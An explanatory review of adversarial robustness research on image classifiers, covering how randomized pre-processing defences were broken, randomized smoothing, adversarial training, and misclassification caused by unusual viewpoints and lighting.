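In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them hid or spoiled the gradients that attacks follow, but adversarial examples still existed. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. They assumed that the attacker knew the network's weights and the range of random distortions, but not which one the defence would apply to a particular image.

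Athalye and colleagues attacked random distortions with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over newly drawn distortions at each step. Xie and colleagues' strongest attack had used 21 fixed combinations of distortions, and Athalye and colleagues found that its perturbations overfitted to them, much as the cat image optimized for five fixed magnifications failed at sizes in between. Random sampling avoided this problem without testing all 12,528 combinations. EOT reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 0.0% with a perturbation budget of about 8 grey levels, whereas the lowest accuracy Xie and colleagues had reported was 32.8%. For every image, the attack produced its chosen label in all ten trials, as required to count as a success.

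Other distortions have no useful gradient. For example, reducing an image to eight levels per colour rounds each pixel value to the nearest level. If the levels are evenly spaced, 95 and 96 both become 109, so the gradient there is zero. But 90 becomes 73, so small changes to the input can still have a large effect.

The solution was to apply the real distortion when computing the network's output, but to ignore it when computing the gradient. If $T$ is the distortion, the approximation is

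$$\nabla_x J(T(x),y) \approx \nabla_z J(z,y)\big|_{z=T(x)}.$$

The simple version of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) treats a small change to the input as if it passed through the distortion unchanged. That is wrong for any single pixel on the staircase, but roughly right on average, because a defence has to keep the distorted image similar to the original. Errors in individual steps of the attack also matter less over many steps. The general method can instead replace the distortion with a smooth approximation. Xu and colleagues later used the simple version to compute gradients through a printer and a phone camera.

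Guo and colleagues expected smoothing and quilting to be hard to attack because both are random and hard to differentiate. Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with BPDA and reduced the accuracy of the strongest of these defences from over 60% to 0%. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, which cleans up the image with a generative model, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 46% to 9%.

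In 2022, *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, showed that these attacks work without EOT, using ordinary PGD with a single random distortion at each step. The original attack on Xie and colleagues' defence had used up to 30,000 gradients per image, but 200 were enough to defeat the defence every time. With 1,000 gradients, an attack on Guo and colleagues' defence succeeded 99% of the time. Because the distortion changes from step to step, taking many small steps averages out the randomness. Averaging within each step, as EOT does, helped only when the defence was much more random.

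Some later defences used more randomness. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) draws on 25 kinds of distortion, each with random settings. According to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), BaRT's designers claimed accuracy under attack 24 times that of adversarial training. Nobody broke BaRT for three years, which Gao and colleagues attribute to its complexity.

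### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, revived a more elaborate form of the idea. Their network receives four versions of each CIFAR image at once, with widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. The method scales each version to full size, shifts it randomly, adds random noise and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The design imitates the small movements of the eye, which give the brain many slightly different views of an object.

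The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the final layer label a dog as a car, earlier layers often still represent a dog. So they trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the outputs with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. It then gives each class one of its highest scores across the layers, such as the third highest, instead of the average, so an attacker can't succeed by strongly fooling just one layer.

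They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8 grey levels, without training on attacked images. Adding that training raised accuracy to about 78% and 51%, above the best previous results.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence with its published code and attacked it with existing methods. The table shows the defence's accuracy on 100 images from each dataset as they strengthened the attack. Each row from the fourth onwards adds a change to the attack above it.

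| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Compute the perturbation without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Add EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning, including a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The attack on CIFAR-10 improved most when the perturbation was computed on a copy of the network that averaged the layers' outputs instead of combining them with CrossMax, and was then used against the real defence. CrossMax had obscured useful gradients because it keeps switching between layers as the scores change, which makes the loss hard to optimise.

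The defence retained some robustness, since an undefended network's accuracy usually falls to almost zero under such attacks. Zhang and colleagues could not test the versions trained on attacked images, which had not been released. Their first evaluation overstated the attack's success because a bug allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. Fort found the bug, and the table shows the corrected results.

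The episode also exposed a weakness in the evidence for the defence. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimized images to fool the defence, the changes often looked to people like the target class, and the two researchers took this as a sign of robustness. Zhang and colleagues reply that a network can have this property, as robust networks often do, without being robust.

### Does learning to ignore the distortion remove the protection?

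Gao and colleagues offer a more general reason why random distortions fail. A network has to recognize distorted images to be useful, so designers often train it on them. But suppose it learned to ignore the distortion completely, so that for every image $x$ and every setting $\theta$

$$F(T_\theta(x)) = F(x),$$

where $F$ is the label the network gives. The defended network would then give exactly the same answers as the undefended one, and any adversarial example for one would fool the other.

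They illustrate the partial case with a classifier whose input is a single number. The input averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the best classifier checks its sign. The defence adds a random number with an average of 1. If the added number also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker may change the input by 0.5, their formulas give the following results.

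| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random addition | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random addition, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The defended classifier is never correct more often under attack than the undefended one. Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the share of correct answers that survive the attack (last column), and by that measure the random addition seems to help until retraining and voting remove the benefit. The share is larger only because the defended classifier has fewer correct answers to begin with.

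Experiments on real networks showed the same pattern. On ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's distortions. Training on the distorted images raised the network's accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

The argument strictly holds only if the distortion leaves the network's classifications unchanged on adversarial images as well as ordinary ones. This condition failed in Xie and colleagues' experiments, where resizing and padding hardly changed Inception v3's classifications of clean photographs but reversed almost all the Carlini and Wagner attacks made without the defence in mind. An attacker who prepares for the distortion removes this difference by choosing a perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image both before and after resizing. Gao and colleagues suggest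 that a better defence would have to make the network's classifications vary only on adversarial images, but they don't know of a general way to design one.

### Randomized smoothing

Random noise can provide real protection if the defender uses it to prove that no small perturbation could change the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved a method that does this. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and returns the label that the network gives most often:

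$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $f$ is the ordinary classifier's label and $g$ is the smoothed one. Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least $p_A$, and every other label has a probability of at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

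can change the smoothed label. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the guaranteed radius is 0.64. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits the known probabilities. With two classes, this turns out to be one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Under that classifier, a perturbation of length $\|\delta\|_2$ reduces the probability of the correct label to

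$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the first example, a perturbation of length 0.5 reduces the correct label's share from 90% to 61%, so it still has a majority. Any real network must do at least as well, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the weights, the noise level and the rest of the method.

The table shows ImageNet results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that covers the given radius.

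| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy without attack | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These radii are small. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by one grey level gives a perturbation of length 1.5. A sticker that turns 100 pixel values from black to white gives one of length 10, so the guarantee doesn't cover stickers or most changes of viewpoint. More noise extends the radius but makes the image harder to recognize. Cohen and colleagues showed that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

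Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them from many noisy copies of the image; Zhang and colleagues give 1,000 as an example. Because these are estimates, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and the defender can choose that chance in advance. Classifying all the copies also takes far more computation than classifying the image once.

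Gao and colleagues also attacked networks protected by this kind of noise and found that training the networks to recognize noisy images made the attacks more successful. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because their budget of 8 grey levels allows a perturbation of length 12 on a 224 by 224 image, far beyond any radius in the table.

### Adversarial training

The most successful defence without a proof is adversarial training, which changes the network instead of the image. In the version that Mądry and colleagues introduced, training looks for weights $w$ that solve

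$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(x+\delta,\,y;\,w)\Big].$$

At each training step, PGD searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the trainer then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. The network has to learn features that a small perturbation can't easily reverse. Training this way takes much more computation than ordinary training because every update requires an attack.

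Athalye and colleagues could not push this defence's accuracy below the claimed level. Under their attacks it was still 47% accurate on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8 grey levels. Results have since improved. In July 2026, Bunzel's *VanillaBench* analysed 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model was 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack with the same budget. The table shows averages for three of the leaderboard's four tests.

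| Dataset | Budget in grey levels | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. Many of the CIFAR comparisons are approximate. Among exact matches, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

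The averages include old models, but even the ten most robust ImageNet models averaged 77.9% on clean images, 13 points below the best ordinary model. Someone who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the ordinary model, since the loss of accuracy affects every image and the protection matters only for attacked ones.

These figures may also overstate robustness, since Zhang and colleagues found that a tailored attack can sometimes do much more damage than AutoAttack. The risk is smaller for adversarial training than for input distortion, because adversarial training doesn't depend on hiding gradients. More fundamentally, the test covers only small changes to each pixel. Athalye and colleagues note that training against such changes gives limited protection against perturbations measured by other distance metrics.

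### Which attackers does input distortion still stop?

Input distortion works well against an attacker who doesn't expect it, particularly one who uses the smallest possible perturbation. It can also hinder an attacker who searches with queries. If the service distorts each query at random, the score may change because of the distortion rather than the attacker's latest change to the image. Gao and colleagues expect this to make it hard for an attacker with few queries to find an image that the classifier consistently misclassifies. With more queries, the attacker may be able to work out which distortions the service uses and average over them on another computer, unless the service keeps changing them.

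The evidence is much less favourable when the attacker has the weights and knows the range of distortions. In a summary of their work, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao and colleagues write that they found no evidence that random distortion works in that setting, apart from the guarantees of randomized smoothing. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) likewise describes random defences as effective against attackers with little or partial knowledge but not against white-box attacks.

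Transfer attacks fall between these cases. Guo and colleagues' defence stopped up to 90% of the perturbations computed on another network, but those attacks weren't designed to survive distortion. Many newer transfer attacks randomly change the image while computing the perturbation, which can also help it survive a defence that resizes or crops the image, even if the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

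## Can viewpoint or lighting alone cause the error?

Resizing or shifting an attacked image can restore its correct label, but the same changes can also make a network mislabel an image with no adversarial pattern. An attacker may therefore need only a particular camera angle or light source.

### Searching over a few physical numbers

To find such a view, researchers usually start with a 3D model of an object and a renderer, the kind of software that draws scenes for games. The renderer turns a short list of numbers $\theta$, such as six for the object's position and orientation, into a picture $R(\theta)$. The network labels the picture, and the search adjusts the numbers to make the true class $y$ less likely:

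$$\max_\theta \; J(R(\theta),\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_{\min} \le \theta \le \theta_{\max}.$$

The limits are meant to keep the object recognizable to people.

With only six parameters to adjust, the attacker doesn't need the network's weights. Estimating the slopes for all six by central differences takes 12 pictures, while doing the same for every pixel value of an image takes 301,056. Random search is also practical. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, compared the two methods by trying to make Inception v3 give chosen wrong labels, taken from its most frequent errors on each object. Random search typically reached the chosen label in 78% of attempts, and central differences in 92%.

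### Familiar objects in strange poses

For their main experiment, Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, which were 20 vehicles and 10 street objects such as traffic lights. They first checked that Inception v3 could recognize the rendered objects. On 36 common views of each, it was 83.23% accurate, slightly better than on ImageNet photographs.

They then rotated each object randomly about all three axes and placed it at random positions within the camera's view, against a plain background and under bright, medium or dim white light. For the median object, the network labelled only 3.09% of these pictures correctly.

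That figure doesn't reflect what a camera on a road would normally see, because the random poses include buses lying on their roofs and objects so distant that they look small. Correct answers were concentrated among objects close to the camera. Some of the pictures would be hard for people too, but people can recognize many that the network misread.

Smaller changes also caused errors. The researchers started from poses that the network had recognized and changed one pose parameter at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically a turn of 8° to 10°, or a sideways shift of two pixels. They tried only 100 random values for each parameter, so a finer search might have found smaller changes.

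Accuracy typically differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between the three light levels. This is weak evidence that lighting doesn't matter, because accuracy was so low that it could hardly fall further.

### Rotating and shifting a flat picture

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used much milder distortions. They rotated ordinary test images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. With 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, they could try all 775 combinations. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks on three datasets.

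| Distortion | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.96% | 92.62% | 99.31% |
| One random choice | 63.39% | 60.93% | 94.23% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 63.12% | 62.69% | 79.84% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 47.83% | 20.13% | 73.32% |
| Worst of 775 combinations | 31.42% | 2.80% | 26.02% |

On ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did barely more damage than one random choice, while ten random choices did much more than either. Mądry and colleagues had found that searches over pixel values reached similar losses from almost any starting point. Here, however, the loss has many low peaks, and a gradient search stops at a nearby one.

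The errors occur even when rotation doesn't push part of the object out of the picture. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to prevent any cropping, the worst combination of rotation and translation reduced ImageNet accuracy from 73.60% to 15.38%.

Training networks to resist pixel perturbations gave them little protection. Under the worst combination, such networks were 6.02% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 1.20% on handwritten digits, where the ordinary network did far better.

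### Views like those in the training data

A network might fail on strange poses because its training photographs rarely show them. Madan, Pfister and colleagues tested this explanation in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021) by controlling the training data. They rendered about half a million pictures of objects in 11 categories, choosing the camera and lighting settings at random from fixed ranges. Each scene had one to four lamps of random colour, size and position. They then looked for errors within the same ranges, starting from a picture that the network had classified correctly. Their search method, CMA-Search, tries many nearby settings and increasingly concentrates on those that mislead the network most.

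The table shows how often the search found an error by changing only the camera or only the lights.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Camera changes | Light changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeIT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
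| DeIT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |

For ResNet18, the changes that caused errors averaged only 1.83% of the permitted range for the camera and 6.52% for the lights. So missing views can't be the whole explanation, and lighting can cause errors by itself. However, these networks already misclassified 18% to 42% of random pictures, so it isn't surprising that a small change was enough to cause an error in many pictures they had classified correctly. The objects were also harder to recognize than real ones because the researchers had replaced their surface colours and patterns with one plain material.

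A simpler experiment partly answers that objection. Madan and colleagues trained small networks to separate two groups of points, each drawn from its own range of numbers. Even networks that were more than 99% accurate had errors close to nearly every point, unless the training set was very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased the data needed almost a hundredfold.

### Bad viewpoints for real objects

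Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, extended the search to objects for which no 3D model exists. They trained a neural radiance field, a network that learns to draw an object from new positions, on about 100 photographs of it. Nobody can hold a camera at exactly the computed position, so they looked for a whole region of bad viewpoints:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[J(R(v),\,y)\big] + \lambda H(p).$$

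Here $p$ is a probability distribution over camera positions and directions $v$, and its entropy $H(p)$ is larger when it is more spread out. The reasoning resembles that of Expectation over Transformation, except that the attacker optimizes the viewpoint instead of the object.

On 100 computer-generated objects, ResNet-50 was 80.72% accurate from ordinary viewpoints. It misclassified 53.98% of views drawn at random from the permitted range and 88.79% of views drawn from the attack's optimized distribution. Random sampling without any optimization therefore achieved more than half of the attack's success rate.

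Dong and colleagues also filmed eight real objects from around the computed viewpoints and tested 100 frames of each. ResNet-50 misclassified seven of the objects in 81% to 100% of frames. It recognized the eighth, an orange, in every frame, presumably because an orange looks much the same from every side. Alcorn and colleagues had found that ball-shaped objects in random poses were far easier to recognize than other objects.

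### Training on bad viewpoints

Adding difficult views to the training data can reduce these errors, but the benefit may not extend to new objects. After Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on difficult poses of their 30 objects, its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, the error rate was still 89.2%.

For flat pictures, choosing training examples by difficulty works better than choosing them at random. Training on random rotations and shifts improved the worst-case accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network by less than three percentage points. When they drew ten distortions of each image and trained on the most harmful one, worst-case accuracy rose from 31.42% to 52.76%, and accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. Voting over several random distortions of each test image raised worst-case accuracy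 to 56%.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, applied the same principle to solid objects. They built 1,000 computer-made objects in 100 classes, trained on nine tenths of them, and searched around each object for several separate regions of viewpoints that caused errors. They also let objects of the same class share these viewpoints, to keep the network from adapting to too narrow a set. The table shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on adversarial views of the computer-made objects.

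| Views added to training | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | ViT-B/16, ordinary | ViT-B/16, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Common | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Random | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| Adversarial | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

The gains on photographs of real objects were much smaller. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.92% to 37.39% on ObjectNet, which includes unusual viewpoints, and from 64.68% to 66.04% on CO3D. Collecting enough real photographs is also difficult. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out that one of the best networks of the time was trained on 300 million images, and that nobody had a comparable collection of objects in unusual poses.

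Ruan and colleagues also adapted randomized smoothing to viewpoints, adding random noise to the camera's position and direction instead of to the pixels. This guarantees that sufficiently small camera movements don't change the classifier's answer. But the classifier has to render the object from many positions, so the guarantee applies to a reconstructed object and not to a single photograph.

### Vision-language models

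Vision-language models recognize more of these views, but they also lose accuracy. In 2023, Ruan and colleagues tested several on adversarial views they had computed against a different network, ViT-B/16. The largest version of BLIP-2 was 83.76% accurate on ordinary views of the computer-made objects and 57.92% on the adversarial ones. A large version of CLIP fell from 76.16% to 48.49%.

*AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that needs only one photograph of each object. The system cuts out the object, estimates its 3D shape, turns, moves or resizes it, and blends it back into the scene. A second network scores how natural the result looks, because a badly drawn object could cause an error that has nothing to do with its pose. GPT-4o's performance at describing these pictures and answering questions about them fell by nearly 50%.

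Lighting can also cause errors in such models. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) describes an attack that relights a photograph with a generative model and searches for lighting that causes an error, without altering pixels individually. Its examples include ordinary photographs that a version of CLIP recognized until the lighting changed.

Tests of the newest models mostly ask them to reason about a change of view, which is a different skill from naming an object:

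- *4MT-VLM* (2026) asks a model to pick out a scene it has already seen from among several alternatives. GPT-5.6 Luna was right every time when the viewpoint stayed the same and 31% of the time when it changed, where guessing would give 25%. Making the wrong alternatives more distinct raised the second figure to 55%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 39% to 85%.
- In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models could tell whether an object had turned 84.2% of the time, but did little better than chance at judging whether it had turned by more or less than 90°.
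- *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports that many models could read a picture both upright and upside down, yet could not predict from the upright version what the inverted one would show.

The last result suggests that a model can recognize a rotated picture and still reason badly about rotation. Low scores on the other two tests are therefore weak evidence that current models would misname a car or a road sign seen from an unusual angle.

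*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tested people and five leading vision networks on 51 objects. Four of the networks recognized every object when it was upright, slightly better than the human average of 98.0%. When the objects were in unusual poses, people with unlimited viewing time clearly outperformed the networks.

### Pixel attacks and physical changes compared

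This does not show that a change of light or viewpoint has the same effect as an adversarial perturbation. Zeng and colleagues attacked 255 rendered pictures with the camera fixed, changing either the pixels or the physical properties of the scene. In both cases, they allowed no pixel value to change by more than 18 grey levels. The table shows how often each attack succeeded and, in brackets, the average size of the successful changes in thousandths of the 0-to-1 scale.

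| What the attack changed | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 100% (7.0) | 100% (6.0) |
| Surface directions | 89.02% (18.7) | 87.84% (11.0) |
| Lighting | 37.65% (43.9) | 18.04% (20.4) |
| Material | 21.57% (19.9) | 3.92% (30.3) |
| All three physical properties | 92.55% (16.7) | 92.55% (11.0) |

Physical changes were less successful than pixel changes and more visible. The most effective kind of physical change was also the least realistic, because it could tilt the surface separately at every pixel. As described earlier, the researchers also tried to reproduce pixel perturbations by physical means, and this failed on all 255 pictures.

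Lighting caused errors less often in Zeng and colleagues' test than in Madan and colleagues' experiment, where it did so in 25% to 65% of cases. But unlike Madan and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues limited how much the pixels could change. They also relied on gradients, which Engstrom and colleagues found unreliable for searches over a few parameters, so a better search might have found lighting that caused more errors.

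### Errors with and without the attack

A moving camera therefore disrupts a perturbation fitted to one view, but it also reaches views that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. These errors are more common when an attacker chooses the view than when the view is random. The worst of Engstrom and colleagues' 775 combinations of rotation and shift cut ImageNet accuracy by 45 points, while random rotations and shifts would cut it by about 13.

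An experiment on a printed or painted attack should therefore also report the network's error rate on the unaltered object, so that readers can calculate the attack gain, which is the increase in error caused by the attack. Suppose Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network misclassifies 50% of randomly rotated and shifted pictures when a pattern is added. It already misclassifies 36.6% of such pictures without the pattern, so the attack gain is only 13.4 percentage points. Lu and colleagues' first stop-sign test had a similar weakness at 1.5 metres, where the detector missed most of the unaltered signs.

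The same check applies to one of Alcorn and colleagues' best-known results. AlexNet misread 99.9% of the poses that Inception v3 had misread with high confidence, but it also misread 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so the first figure is little evidence that errors transfer between networks. Better evidence of shared weaknesses is that, on the poses Inception v3 had misread, 10.1% of AlexNet's errors and 27.7% of ResNet-50's gave the same wrong label as Inception v3, out of a thousand possible labels.
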